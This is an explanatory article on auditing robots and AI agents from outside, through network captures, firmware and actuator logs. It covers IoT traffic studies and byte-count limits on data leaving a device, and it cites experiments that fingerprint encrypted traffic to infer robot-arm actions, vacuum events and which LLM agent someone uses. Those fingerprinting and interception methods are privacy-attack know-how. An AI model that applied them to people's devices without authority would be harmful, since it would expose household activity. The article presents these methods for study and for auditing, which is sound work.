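# Auditing Robots and Other Embodied AI from the Outside: Network Traffic, Firmware and Logs

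## What can be observed from outside a robot, and what an audit claims

In an outside audit of a robot, someone examines a deployed device without the maker's cooperation, relying on what they can observe or extract from it. The auditor may be a university lab, a consumer group, a regulator or an owner with a laptop, and the device may be a vacuum cleaner, a car, a humanoid or a software agent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), a study of the access that AI audits need, points out that third-party auditors sometimes do not tell the organisation that they are examining it, so they have very little access.

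Outside auditors have mainly three kinds of evidence: network traffic, firmware and actuator logs. Firmware is the software stored on the device, including the operating system, the control programs and any model files. An actuator log records the commands sent to motors and other moving parts, and the positions, currents or forces measured in return. What an auditor can prove with each kind of evidence depends on which part of the machine it comes from.

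### From an instruction to a movement

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), divide a robot built on large AI models into seven parts. Perception turns raw sensor readings into observations. A planner breaks an instruction into steps. A policy, which is a learned model or program, chooses the next action based on sensor readings and instructions. A motion controller converts that action into commands that the joints can physically follow, and the hardware executes them. Middleware carries messages between these programs. The seventh part, outside the robot's body, consists of cloud services, external tools, and the systems that receive telemetry, the status data that a device reports to its maker or operator. In many recent robots, one model serves as both planner and policy. Engineers call it a vision-language-action model,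 or VLA, because it takes in images and text and outputs movements.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid controller with three layers. Given an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter", the slowest layer interprets the scene and the instruction and produces a goal, encoded as numbers rather than words. The middle layer combines that goal with data from the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint positions to set a target for every joint, including the fingers, 200 times a second. The fastest layer turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot upright. Figure's main demonstration is a dishwasher task with 61 actions that lasts four minutes. At the stated rates, the controller would produce 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 sets of motor commands in that time.

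A robot can carry out many actions from a single decision. *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on making robot control models run faster, describes a loop of observing, inferring and executing. At each inference, the policy receives the camera images, the instruction and the joint angles, and produces a chunk of S future actions. The robot carries out these actions before the next observation. A task with N inferences therefore takes between (N−1)S+1 and NS actions, because the robot may finish partway through the last chunk. With chunks of 50, ten inferences produce 451 to 500 executed actions, so an auditor with a log of 500 actions may be looking at only ten decisions. Each action is typically a set of joint positions, velocities or torques, according to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), and longer chunks make motion smoother but reactions slower.

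Some of a robot's computing can happen outside the robot. *NebulaVLA* (2026) pairs a planner that runs about 10 times a second with a controller that runs about 20 times a second, and the two can run on separate machines. If a maker puts the planner in a data centre, a copy of the robot's storage will not contain it.

A person can also control the robot instead of the policy. 1X, which makes the home robot NEO, offers a phone app for scheduling chores and monitoring the robot. It also offers a mode in which a company expert supervises the robot remotely at scheduled times. Fortune (2025) reported that an employee in a virtual-reality headset can access the robot's body and cameras, and that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter.

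### Where an outsider can look

The network link is the easiest place to observe a robot from outside. Most household robots reach the internet through the owner's Wi-Fi, so an owner who controls the router can record every packet that passes through it. This recording misses anything the robot sends through a cellular modem or directly to a phone over Bluetooth, which takes other equipment to capture. It can show that video reached the vendor's server, but not who watched it or how long the company kept it.

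A second source of evidence is the stored firmware, which an auditor may be able to copy from the device's memory chips or from an update file. It is useful for finding out what the device could do, but it is a poor record of what the device did because it can contain programs that have not run for months.

Logs give more direct evidence of what a robot did than network traffic or firmware. An actuator log can show that a wheel motor received a command and that the wheel turned. But the robot's own software writes the log, so the maker chooses what to record and how long to keep it.

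Anyone can film a robot's movements without access to its systems, and the footage does not depend on the robot's software reporting accurately. But the same movement can have several causes. NEO folding a shirt under its own policy may look much like NEO folding a shirt while an employee controls it remotely. Figure describes the run in its dishwasher video as fully autonomous, which may well be true, but viewers cannot confirm it from the video. The Decoder treated the absence of human intervention as the company's claim and noted that there was no data on error rates or on the number of attempts behind the footage.

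In *SoK*, a review of 89 studies of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) found that security problems recur at the interfaces between a robot's layers, where one subsystem passes data to another. These interfaces are probably useful to auditors too, because data must take an agreed form to cross them.

### Encryption, messaging and updates

Most traffic on the network link is now encrypted, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. The two ends agree on secret keys and encrypt everything they exchange, so someone in between cannot read the content or alter it unnoticed. An observer can still see packet metadata, which consists of the packets' sizes, times, directions and addresses.

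In the standard *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, Rescorla (2026) warns that the length and timing of encrypted packets leak information, most easily when there are only a few possible messages to tell apart. TLS lets an application pad its messages or send dummy traffic during silences, but does not require either, and Rescorla expects robust defences to add delay and extra traffic. If a robot has only a short list of routine activities, they seem relatively easy to identify from its encrypted traffic.

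The destination is also partly visible. In ordinary TLS 1.3, the robot sends the server's name unencrypted at the start of the connection. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues specify an extension that encrypts this name. They note that this alone does not hide the server's identity, because its IP address remains visible and the robot's earlier lookup of that address may be too. If many services share the address, the auditor can learn only the hosting provider from it.

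A robot often uses MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol, inside the encrypted connection. In OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019), a client publishes messages under a topic name, and a server forwards each one to every client subscribed to that topic. A vacuum might publish its battery level, for example, and the owner's phone would receive it as a subscriber. An auditor watching the robot's own link can see messages going to the server but can't tell how many other subscribers receive them.

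Programs inside the robot also exchange messages. Many robots run ROS 2, an open framework for robot software, which by default sends these messages using a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors*, in the ROS 2 documentation, also lists an alternative, Zenoh. DDS can encrypt messages and check who sent them, but *ROS 2 Security*, in the same documentation, states that these protections are off by default. Even after a maker turns them on, a program with faulty security settings will still start without protection unless the maker also selects strict enforcement. On a robot with the default settings, camera frames and joint commands may therefore travel between programs in readable form, and an auditor who can reach the internal network may see far more there than on the encrypted link to the cloud.

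Findings about a robot's firmware can become outdated after an over-the-air update, in which the robot downloads new firmware through a network connection, ideally checks that it comes from the maker, and installs it. The update can replace all of the robot's software, including the policy. 1X advertises that NEO arrives with basic autonomy and grows in capability over time, which presumably means that its software or the models behind it will change after the sale. Every finding about firmware therefore needs a version number and a date.

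### Capability, conduct and absence

An audit can make three kinds of claims, which should be distinguished. A capability claim is that a device can do something, such as stream video to a server. A conduct claim is that a device did something during a stated period of observation. An absence claim is that a device never does something, or would not do it under other conditions.

Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum with a camera records the traffic on every link the vacuum has, and the vacuum sends its pictures unencrypted, so the owner can read them. At 10:14 one morning, the vacuum sends an image of the living room to a server. That image establishes a conduct claim, that the vacuum sent a picture of the room at 10:14, and a capability claim, that the vacuum can send pictures, at least with the firmware it had that morning. Conduct always implies capability, but the reverse is not true.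 A working upload routine in the firmware would support the capability claim even if the vacuum had never sent a picture.

The wording of a claim has to match the evidence. If the connection had been encrypted, the same capture would have shown only that the vacuum sent a given number of kilobytes to a given address at 10:14. The auditor would need a further argument to claim that the data was a picture.

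Suppose the owner watches for thirty days and no picture leaves. This establishes a useful negative conduct claim, "The vacuum sent no pictures over these links during these thirty days." It is not enough to establish the absence claim "The vacuum never sends pictures of the home," because the vacuum might upload an image only when it gets stuck under a sofa, when a support technician asks for one, or after next month's update.

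Even a long period of watching can miss rare behaviour. If the vacuum had a one-in-a-thousand chance of uploading a picture each day, thirty days of watching would show no upload about 97% of the time, and a thousand days would still show none about 37% of the time. If the upload instead depends on a condition that never arises in the owner's house, watching there will never reveal it.

An auditor can also support an absence claim by examining how a device is built. A vacuum with no radio and no network port cannot stream video, but the auditor has to take the vacuum apart to confirm that it has neither, and the conclusion holds only if they missed nothing. This method mostly doesn't work for a connected robot with a camera, because the parts it would use for prohibited recording or streaming are there for legitimate reasons. That limitation matters because the assurances owners care about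 most, such as "we never record you", tend to be absence claims.

### Why "black-box" is a loose term for this

People often call audits from outside "black-box" audits, a term with a fairly exact meaning in the literature on AI auditing. Cen and Alur define black-box access as the ability to query a model with inputs the auditor chooses and observe the outputs, without seeing how the model works inside. They compare this to crash-testing a car. Access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, is like also being able to inspect every component of the car. They use "white-box access" to mean access to the weights, the source code and the training procedure, though typically not the training data. Which kind of access an audit needs is disputed.

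An outside audit of a robot can have more than black-box access in some respects and less in others. Firmware analysis exposes the code, but the policy may remain opaque. Figure says that its fastest layer, a network with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. With patience, an auditor who extracted the C++ could have read the rules by which the robot kept its balance, whereas one who extracts the network finds 10 million numbers. If the model file is encrypted or sits on a server, the auditor has roughly what Cen and Alur call the model's skeleton, meaning its architecture and its connections to other components, without the weights. They warn that models with identical skeletons can behave very differently.

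An auditor who only watches a device has less than black-box access, because the device's users and surroundings determine its inputs. Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which evaluate past behaviour, from prospective ones, which can test how a system would behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Passive watching yields only retrospective evidence, the kind that supports conduct claims. An auditor who chooses the inputs can look for conditions that trigger a behaviour, such as a sofa that makes a robot vacuum upload a picture, but can run only a finite number of tests.

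It seems better to describe access part by part. Gong and colleagues do something like this in their review, grading access to the component under study, rather than to the whole robot, as none, black-box, gray-box or white-box. Under that scheme, an auditor could have white-box access to a humanoid's messaging software, black-box access to its onboard policy and no access to its cloud planner. Even the black-box grade overstates access to a robot's policy when the maker controls some of the inputs. The owner of a NEO can choose the spoken request and rearrange the furniture, but can't control the commands that come from the vendor's server or a remote expert.

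## Measuring where a device sends its data

Much of the practical knowledge about recording a robot's traffic comes from labs that study the Internet of Things, which covers everyday internet-connected objects such as light bulbs, televisions and fridges. These labs buy devices in ordinary shops and test them without the makers' help. For *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices*, Ren, Dubois and colleagues (2019) tested 81 devices this way, 46 at Northeastern University in Boston and 35 at Imperial College London. The devices are old now, but the procedure is still a good template for examining a robot.

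### Recording, labelling and comparing

The auditor starts by setting up a gateway, a computer that every device must go through to reach the internet. In both labs this was a Linux server that also provided the Wi-Fi. It saved every packet and kept a separate file for each device.

A recording is much more useful if the auditor knows what the device was doing at the time, so Ren and colleagues divided theirs into labelled periods. For start-up, they plugged in a device and recorded it untouched for two minutes. For each function, such as turning on a lamp or watching a camera's picture remotely, they first let the device run for two minutes to keep start-up traffic out of the recording. They then recorded from just before the action until at least 5 to 15 seconds after it ended. For idle periods, they left the devices alone for about eight hours a night for a week in each lab, 112 hours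 in total.

They automated most of the actions with phone software and a synthesised voice, and usually repeated each one at least 30 times. They did the rest by hand, at least three times each. The study included 32,030 automated tests, 2,069 manual tests and 487 start-ups, for a total of 34,586.

Comparing the periods shows which function causes which flow of data. A server that appears in all 30 recordings of someone watching the camera remotely, but on none of the idle nights, very probably has something to do with the video. A server that appears in every period is more likely doing background work, such as setting the device's clock. The repetitions matter because a device may happen to check the time just as the auditor presses a button.

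A gateway can link a flow to a function, but not to a program inside the device. On an office computer, system logs can identify the program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, points to logs that record which program looked up a server's name or opened a connection. It gives an example rule that flags any program that looks up a language model's server and then starts a command shell. A robot's owner seldom has logs like these and would usually have to get into the robot's software to obtain them.

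### From an address to a company and a country

The packets show only a numerical IP address for each destination. To find its name, Ren and colleagues checked whether the device had just looked up a domain name and received that address in reply. If it hadn't, they searched for a name in the readable part of the connection. If that also failed, they looked up the address's owner in a public register.

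They then sorted the companies by their relation to the device. A first party is the device's maker or a related company. A support party rents out computing or delivers content for others, as Amazon's cloud business does. They counted all other companies, including advertisers and tracking companies, as third parties.

Rented servers make this sorting less informative. In the US lab, 31 of the 46 devices contacted a server belonging to Amazon, mostly because their makers rent computing there. If the auditor finds no domain name, they may learn only that the server belongs to Amazon. Home connections cause a similar problem. A Wansview security camera contacted 52 destinations, some of them in residential networks. For those addresses, the register lists the internet provider, not the household.

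Identifying the country is harder still, because an IP address doesn't contain the machine's location. Public databases estimate locations, partly from registration records, but a company can register a block of addresses in one country and use it in another. Ren and colleagues checked such databases by hand and found them "highly inaccurate", so they instead used a tool called Passport, which combines several location sources with traceroutes. A traceroute lists the routers on the way to a server and how long each takes to reply.

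Timing can rule out some locations. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the request is at most about 400 kilometres away, whatever the database lists. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, since congestion and detours also cause delay. Even when the auditor locates the server correctly, the company can copy the data from there to another country.

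The auditor's location also affects which destinations a device contacts. Ren and colleagues linked their labs with a tunnel that made the American devices appear to be in Britain, and vice versa. A Xiaomi rice cooker in the US lab normally used Alibaba's cloud but contacted a different Chinese company, Kingsoft, when its traffic went through London. A list of destinations is therefore valid for a particular place as well as a particular date.

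### What the 81 devices sent

Of the 81 devices, 72 contacted at least one company other than the maker, but most of these companies' destinations belonged to support parties, not third parties. The US devices contacted 98 support-party destinations and 7 third-party ones, and the UK devices contacted 87 and 5. A destination outside their region was contacted by 83.8% of the UK devices and 56% of the US devices, but most of the traffic from both labs ended in the United States, where many of the servers were.

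The destinations varied across the labelled periods. In the US lab, devices contacted 40 support-party destinations while idle and 85 during the controlled tests. Most contact with third parties happened at start-up. An auditor who records a robot only when it is already running or sitting on its charger could miss much of this traffic.

Televisions contacted more third parties than any other kind of device. Nearly all of them contacted Netflix, although the researchers had not set up a Netflix account on any of them. This gave Netflix at least the model of the television at a given address. Smart speakers contacted no third parties and encrypted more of their traffic than most other devices, so they look quite good on a list of destinations.

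But the speakers sometimes sent data when they shouldn't have. For six months, 36 participants used the US lab as a studio apartment, and some complained that Amazon's Alexa speakers woke up during normal conversation. The researchers found that sentences beginning with "I like" and a word starting with S, such as "I like Star Trek", could activate them. Amazon's devices typically detected the mistake only after sending the whole sentence to Amazon. The traffic went to the expected company over the expected connection, and only people in the room noticed the problem.

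Two video doorbells also behaved unexpectedly. A Ring doorbell recorded video whenever someone moved in front of it, which the company disclosed only in the fine print of its privacy policy. A Zmodo doorbell uploaded snapshots when it was switched on and whenever someone moved in front of it. The researchers found no documentation for this feature and no way to turn it off. A program that recognises activities from packet patterns had flagged the most suspicious cases, which the researchers then tried to reproduce by hand. They needed this manual check because the program's detections could be false alarms. On the idle nights, it had reported 1,845 movements in front of the Zmodo doorbell in 28 hours, and the researchers couldn't establish whether these were real recordings.

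### Later audits, including toys and robots

Ren and colleagues ignored traffic that stayed inside the home network. *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied that traffic. In slides about the work, Girish shows an Apple TV broadcasting its hardware address and device ID to every other device on the network, under a device name that includes the owner's name. A survey, *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024), describes research finding that phone apps, and other companies' code inside them, could collect such information. A phone could therefore send an identifier broadcast by a robot out of the house, and an auditor who records only the robot's traffic would miss it.

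The survey also criticises the field for concentrating on devices in the EU and the US. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) covers 108 hours of traffic from 77 devices on the Chinese market, including 29 cameras. The researchers operated devices with a phone, first on the home network and then away from it.

AI toys are perhaps the household devices most similar to a home robot that talks. University of Basel's *Featured on SRF News* describes a 2024 traffic study of Grok, an AI toy from the company Curio. The toy sent a continuous stream of data to servers for as long as it was switched on, and the researchers concluded that it could serve for audio surveillance. They observed the stream but had to infer its content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a second-hand summary of the study, puts the stream at 32.4 kilobytes a second and describes it as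 encrypted. That is close to the 32 kilobytes a second needed for audio at 256 kilobits a second, but a similar volume can't prove that the toy was sending sound.

University of Basel researchers also examined twelve smart toys, including the Moorebot, a mobile robot with a camera and microphone. Their clearest example of data collection is the Toniebox, an audio player that children operate with figurines. According to *How smart toys spy on kids*, it records when a child switches it on, which figurine the child uses and where the child rewinds, and sends this data to the manufacturer.

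Other toy audits look mainly for weaknesses. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) hired the security firm 7ASecurity to hack ten popular connected toys, though Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025) gives the number as eight. 7ASecurity concluded that people could misuse many of the toys to spy on families, but this doesn't show that anyone has.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) recounts the 2025 disclosure that robots from the Chinese maker Unitree kept a continuous connection to the company's servers through a service called CloudSail. Sabouri describes the connection as potential backdoor access without the operator's knowledge. A gateway recording can show that such a connection exists, but establishing whether anyone used it to access a robot requires separate evidence.

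### Checking a device against a declared profile

An auditor with a list of destinations often can't easily tell which are improper. Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), an internet standard published in 2019 as RFC 8520, provides something to check the list against. The maker writes a file that lists the servers the device needs to reach and the protocols it needs to use. The device gives the network the file's web address, and the network can then fetch the file and block all other traffic. Ren and colleagues note that other parties can write such profiles too, and that researchers were already working on ways to check automatically whether a device complies.

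Suppose a robot vacuum's MUD profile lists only an update server and a messaging server. If the vacuum contacts an advertising company, it has violated its own maker's declaration, and the auditor can show this without establishing what traffic is normal for a vacuum. Compliance is weaker evidence, because MUD covers destinations and protocols but not content. The vacuum would fit the profile whether it sent battery levels or photographs to the messaging server. A maker could also write the profile so broadly that almost nothing would violate it.

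This gap is important for robots. In their review of robots built on large AI models, Gong and colleagues discuss robots that send camera images to an outside service for object recognition. Even if the destination is legitimate and the connection is encrypted, the images may show far more of a room than the service needs to find a cup.

### Reading the content

Some auditors learn more by reading the data itself, which occasionally takes no special effort because the data is unencrypted. Every device that Ren and colleagues tested sent at least one unencrypted flow, although they found little personal information in these flows. One exception was a Xiaomi camera that sent its hardware address and the date and hour unencrypted to a server in Amazon's cloud each time it detected motion. The same transmission included a video.

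It can be hard to tell whether a flow is encrypted. Standard analysis software could not classify 46% of the traffic in the two labs, so the researchers measured how random the bytes looked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Encrypted web traffic averaged 0.85 and readable text 0.25. But unencrypted video from a phone scored 0.873, because compression also removes patterns from data. Random-looking bytes from a robot with a camera therefore don't prove that the robot encrypts its video.

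For encrypted connections, an auditor can try an intercepting proxy, a program placed between the device and the server that decrypts the traffic, records it, and encrypts it again before passing it on. To do this, the proxy has to impersonate the server. Servers prove their identity with a signed file called a certificate, and a well-built device rejects any certificate that wasn't signed by an authority it trusts. The owner of a phone or laptop can usually add the proxy to the list of trusted authorities, but a robot vacuum generally has no such setting. Some makers also program the device to accept only particular certificates or keys, a practice called certificate pinning.

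Ren and colleagues tried interception in preliminary work but gave it up because it failed most of the time and revealed little more when it succeeded. It also often made devices malfunction, so the researchers would have been measuring behaviour their own test had caused. Interception is more practical when the data passes through a phone. The Markup's *We Tested Kids' Smart Toys for Privacy. Here's How You Can Too* (2024) recommends it for Bluetooth toys, which typically depend on a phone app. If a device accepts an auditor's proxy without having been configured to trust it, that is itself a security finding, since anyone else on the path could also intercept the device's traffic.

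### What a byte count can rule out

An auditor can count the bytes a device sends over a link no matter how strong the encryption is, and this count limits how much data could have left by that link. If the device sent B bytes during some period, a file that can't be compressed to B bytes or less can't have been sent whole over that link in that period.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent with human supervision to examine the Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower with a camera, a laser scanner and satellite positioning. Several of them work at Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, so they may have a reason to describe the results as alarming, but their measurements are specific. In one session, the mower's telemetry connection carried 566,669 bytes in 8,472 packets, or about 67 bytes per packet. The mower sent a short status signal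 every 5 seconds and a longer report, including its location, every 30 seconds, for a total of 14 messages a minute. With at least one packet per message, the session can't have lasted much more than ten hours.

The mower also held a 206-megabyte point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the property built from laser measurements. The map was about 364 times as large as all the data the connection carried. Even compressed to a hundredth of its size, it would have been more than three times too large, so the full map did not leave over that connection during that session. The stored camera images totaled 18 megabytes, about 32 times as much as the connection carried, but it could have carried a single compressed photograph.

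Small amounts of data can be just as sensitive, and the limit is little help there. One location every 30 seconds comes to 2,880 a day. At 16 bytes per pair of coordinates, these would fit into 46 kilobytes, about a twelfth of what the mower sent in the session. In this case the connection was unencrypted, so the locations could be read directly.

The limit also depends on how a device can process its data before sending it. At the 256 kilobits a second mentioned for the Grok toy, 566,669 bytes would hold about 18 seconds of sound. But a robot that turned speech into text on board would need only about 54 kilobytes for an hour of continuous talk, assuming 150 words a minute and six bytes a word, so the same number of bytes would hold about ten hours of conversation. As robots run more capable models on board, a low byte count will probably become less reassuring.

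The Hookii count covers only one connection. The mower's own logs recorded more than 20 attempts to upload files over a different connection within about 40 seconds, so a limit for the whole Wi-Fi link would have to include those as well. The count also does not identify who ultimately received the data. Using data from the vendor's message server, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an outside client of that server had downloaded about 725 megabytes during a 49-day connection. No recording in the owner's home could have shown this.

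The mower also has a 4G modem, whose traffic bypasses the home gateway. The researchers found no documented way for the owner to turn it off, and the paper gives no byte count for it. The mower could not have sent the map over the telemetry connection, but it might have sent it through the modem that same afternoon, and even a complete recording of the owner's Wi-Fi traffic would not show whether it did.

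Even a robot without a modem can bypass the home gateway. The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot in the same paper, connects by Bluetooth to an app on the owner's phone, which connects to the vendor's cloud. The cloud platform's specification provides for 126 bytes of position data every 0.7 seconds, or about 650 kilobytes an hour. As The Markup points out for Bluetooth toys, the phone may send such data over its cellular connection, where the home gateway can't record it.

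## Inferring a robot's or agent's actions from encrypted traffic

A byte count puts an upper bound on how much data a robot could have sent, but it reveals little about what the robot was doing. Encryption leaves the pattern of the packets visible, and that pattern can reveal more. A robot loading a dishwasher may exchange quite different messages from one sitting on its charger.

Traffic fingerprinting means recognizing an activity, device or model from patterns in encrypted traffic. Much of the research has been on websites. Someone watching an encrypted connection can often tell which page a person is loading by comparing the packets with recorded traffic from known pages. Most papers that apply fingerprinting to robots and AI agents present it as an attack on privacy, but auditors can use the same techniques on a robot they own.

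### How a classifier learns from traces

The starting point is a trace, which lists the time, size and direction of each packet and nothing else. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, define it as

F = {(t₁, s₁, d₁), (t₂, s₂, d₂), …, (tₙ, sₙ, dₙ)}

where tᵢ is the time of packet i counted from the start of the trace, sᵢ is its size and dᵢ is its direction. If a robot sends 300 bytes and receives 120 bytes 40 milliseconds later, the trace is {(0, 300, out), (0.04, 120, in)}.

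To train a classifier, the auditor collects traces with known labels. They might make a robot arm pour water fifty times and press a key fifty times, cutting the recording at the start and end of each action. A program then turns each trace into features, such as the average packet size, the number of incoming packets and the longest pause. The classifier learns which features go with which label, and can then label a new trace. The auditor measures its accuracy on labelled traces they kept out of training.

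An accuracy figure means little without the number of possible labels. Random guessing is right half the time with two labels and 10% of the time with ten. It also matters whether the test is closed-world, with only activities the classifier was trained on, or open-world, with unknown activities as well, as there would be in a home. A simple classifier trained on four of a robot arm's actions will label a fifth action as one of those four.

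### Drones and robot arms

Researchers tried this on drones before they tried it on robot arms. *PiNcH* (2019) describes a way to detect a remotely piloted drone from its encrypted traffic. In *Machine Learning-Based Delay-Aware UAV Detection and Operation Mode Identification*, Alipour-Fanid, Dabaghchian and colleagues (2019) both detected drones and identified what they were doing. They used a laptop to record the encrypted Wi-Fi signals between consumer drones and their controllers. For four drone models, their classifiers distinguished up to eight modes, including standby, hovering and flying in various directions, with 88.5% to 98.2% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test, because the operator held a single command throughout each recording.

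A laptop could recognise a drone from up to 70 metres away in clear view, or 40 metres through a wall or trees, so Wi-Fi fingerprinting doesn't require access to the owner's router.

*Can You Still See Me?* (Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja, 2022) applied the idea to a uArm Swift Pro, a small robot arm that received commands from a laptop over TLS. The arm made seven kinds of movement, along one, two or all three of its axes. The researchers emulated the network between the laptop and the arm in software, which let them add delay and packet loss.

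With movements of one millimetre and no added delay or loss, the classifier was right about 60% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It found 97% of the movements along all three axes, but only 31% of those along the Y and Z axes together. When it labelled a movement as being along the X and Y axes, it was right only 21% of the time. With movements of 10 and 25 millimetres, it identified none of the movements along the X and Z axes together.

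Sequences of movements were easier to recognise. Shah and colleagues programmed the arm to imitate four warehouse jobs. The classifier recognised pushing and pulling in 97% of cases, packing in 88%, and picking up and placing an object in 84%.

Delay and packet loss unexpectedly made the traffic easier to interpret. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the classifier identified all seven movements perfectly. Even when the emulated network dropped half the packets, it found at least 83% of each kind of movement. Shah and colleagues suggest that delay made round-trip times and the gaps between packets differ more from one movement to another. But it isn't clear why a delay that applies to all movements should make them easier to tell apart.

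The rise could instead come from the test setup. The researchers divided individual command packets at random into training, validation and test sets. In their analysis, the time of the packet influenced the classifier more than any other feature. If they recorded each kind of movement in a separate session, the classifier may have learned to recognise the session rather than the movement. Packets from the same session would have been in both the training set and the test set, so this would have raised the test accuracy. A test on sessions recorded on a different day could show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the random split. The 60% figure comes from the same kind of split, so it may also be too high.

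### Matching known commands

Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, studied larger actions on a different arm, the Kinova Gen3. A workstation sent it encrypted commands, following the researchers' scripts. The arm picked up and placed an object, poured water, turned on a switch and pressed a key, each 50 times, for 200 samples in total. The researchers varied the speeds, object positions and order of commands, so two samples of the same action could look quite different.

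They first tried four classifiers designed for websites. The two that use hand-picked features reached 69.5% and 71.5% accuracy, while the two based on deep learning reached only 26.5% and 29.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Deep learning usually needs far more than 200 examples, so this was not a fair test of it. The researchers also think all four classifiers missed important details, such as exactly when each command occurred.

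Their own method searches the trace for known commands. Moving the arm in a straight line and closing its gripper, for example, produce different packet patterns, and these look similar each time the workstation sends the same command. The method slides a recorded pattern along the trace and calculates how well the two match at each position. One version of this calculation, called correlation, is

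r[m] = Σₙ x[n] · y[n + m]

where x is the known pattern, y is the observed traffic, and m is how far the pattern has moved along it. Suppose the pattern is [5, 2] and the traffic is [1, 1, 5, 2, 1], in hundreds of bytes. At the start, the sum is 5×1 + 2×1 = 7. One step along, it is 5×1 + 2×5 = 15. Two steps along, where the traffic matches the pattern, it is 5×5 + 2×2 = 29, and after one more step it falls to 12. The peak shows where the command probably occurred. Large packets would raise the sum even without a match, so the researchers rescaled the data and counted only results above a threshold.

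They used correlation for commands that recur, such as adjusting the gripper's speed. For one-off commands, such as moving in a straight line, they used a closely related calculation called convolution:

(y ∗ h)[n] = Σₘ y[m] · h[n − m]

Here h is the known pattern. Convolution reverses the pattern before sliding it along the traffic, so the two calculations are identical if the pattern is symmetrical.

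The matches show roughly which commands the arm received, how long they lasted and how far apart they were. A final classifier combined this information with general statistics about the trace and correctly identified the action in 194 of 200 samples (97%). It sometimes confused picking and placing with pouring, since both involve closing and opening the gripper. It also sometimes confused pressing a key with turning on a switch.

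Pattern matching accounts for only part of the 97% accuracy. Two of the three most important features were general statistics, the number of incoming packets and a measure of the gaps between outgoing ones. Tang and colleagues also seem to have chosen the matching threshold by comparing accuracies on the same 200 samples, which would slightly inflate the result. Still, 97% is far above guessing, and it took only 50 examples of each action. Padding packets to hide their sizes can lower the accuracy, but it adds considerable traffic.

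### A robot vacuum in two homes

A test in a second home is a better guide to how fingerprinting would work in practice. Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, recorded an iRobot Roomba i7 in two Norwegian cities, first Oslo and later Drammen. They began by leaving it alone in Oslo for 14 days. Of the 5,052,284 packets they captured, only 4,010 remained after they removed routine network traffic, so there was little background activity to hide an event.

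They then triggered six events ten times each. Four were cleanings, started by another smart device, the phone app, a schedule or the button on the robot. The other two were using the app and removing the dust bin. For each event, they looked for packet sizes that appeared near the start of all ten recordings. These sets differed between events, so an observer could tell that the vacuum was cleaning and what had started it. A button press shows that someone is at home. None of the events involved the route the robot chose or the rooms it entered.

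Only some of these signatures worked in Drammen, although the vacuum was the same one, reset to factory settings. The six packet sizes that marked a scheduled cleaning appeared in all ten scheduled cleanings there. But the signature of a cleaning started from the app included an incoming packet of 1,239 bytes, which appeared in none of the ten app-started cleanings. The signature of a button-started cleaning also failed all ten times. Some packet sizes may depend on the home's map or the user's settings. An auditor who trained a classifier in a lab would therefore need to check it again in the owner's home, and probably after each over-the-air update.

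Few studies so far have analyzed the encrypted traffic of robots. The June 2026 review by Gong and colleagues covers 96 papers on robots built on large AI models, but its paragraph on traffic analysis cites only three studies, one on a robot vacuum and two on industrial or collaborative robots. These robots are controlled in far simpler ways than a humanoid that runs a vision-language-action model.

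### Software agents

Researchers have collected much larger datasets on AI agents without bodies, because thousands of sessions can be run automatically. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a system that analyses encrypted traffic between a user and an online agent. Some activities are easy to distinguish by eye. When an agent generates an image, its traffic starts with a text description, then pauses before a large burst of data, while ordinary conversation produces a more even flow.

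AgentPrint divides each trace into short periods, counts the packets and bytes in each, and passes the counts to a neural network. It distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents someone was using with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing. Its F1 score for this task, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866 out of 1.

These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers wrote prompts that reliably triggered each agent's speciality. They note that an agent built to write emails may answer a casual health question without using its special functions, which would produce no distinctive traffic.

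The list of agents someone uses can also hint at their job. Zhang and colleagues divided occupations into 12 groups and let the system make three guesses for each person. One of the guesses was right for 69.1% of the 49 real users, compared with 25% for random guesses.

In a larger benchmark from September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of ten language models in 100 separate sessions, for a total of 60,000 exchanges. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates for each model. When they increased the number of models from 5 to 20, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 92.2%. But all the models were fairly small, openly available and run on the lab's own server, so the result doesn't show that someone could distinguish the largest commercial models on their companies' servers equally well.

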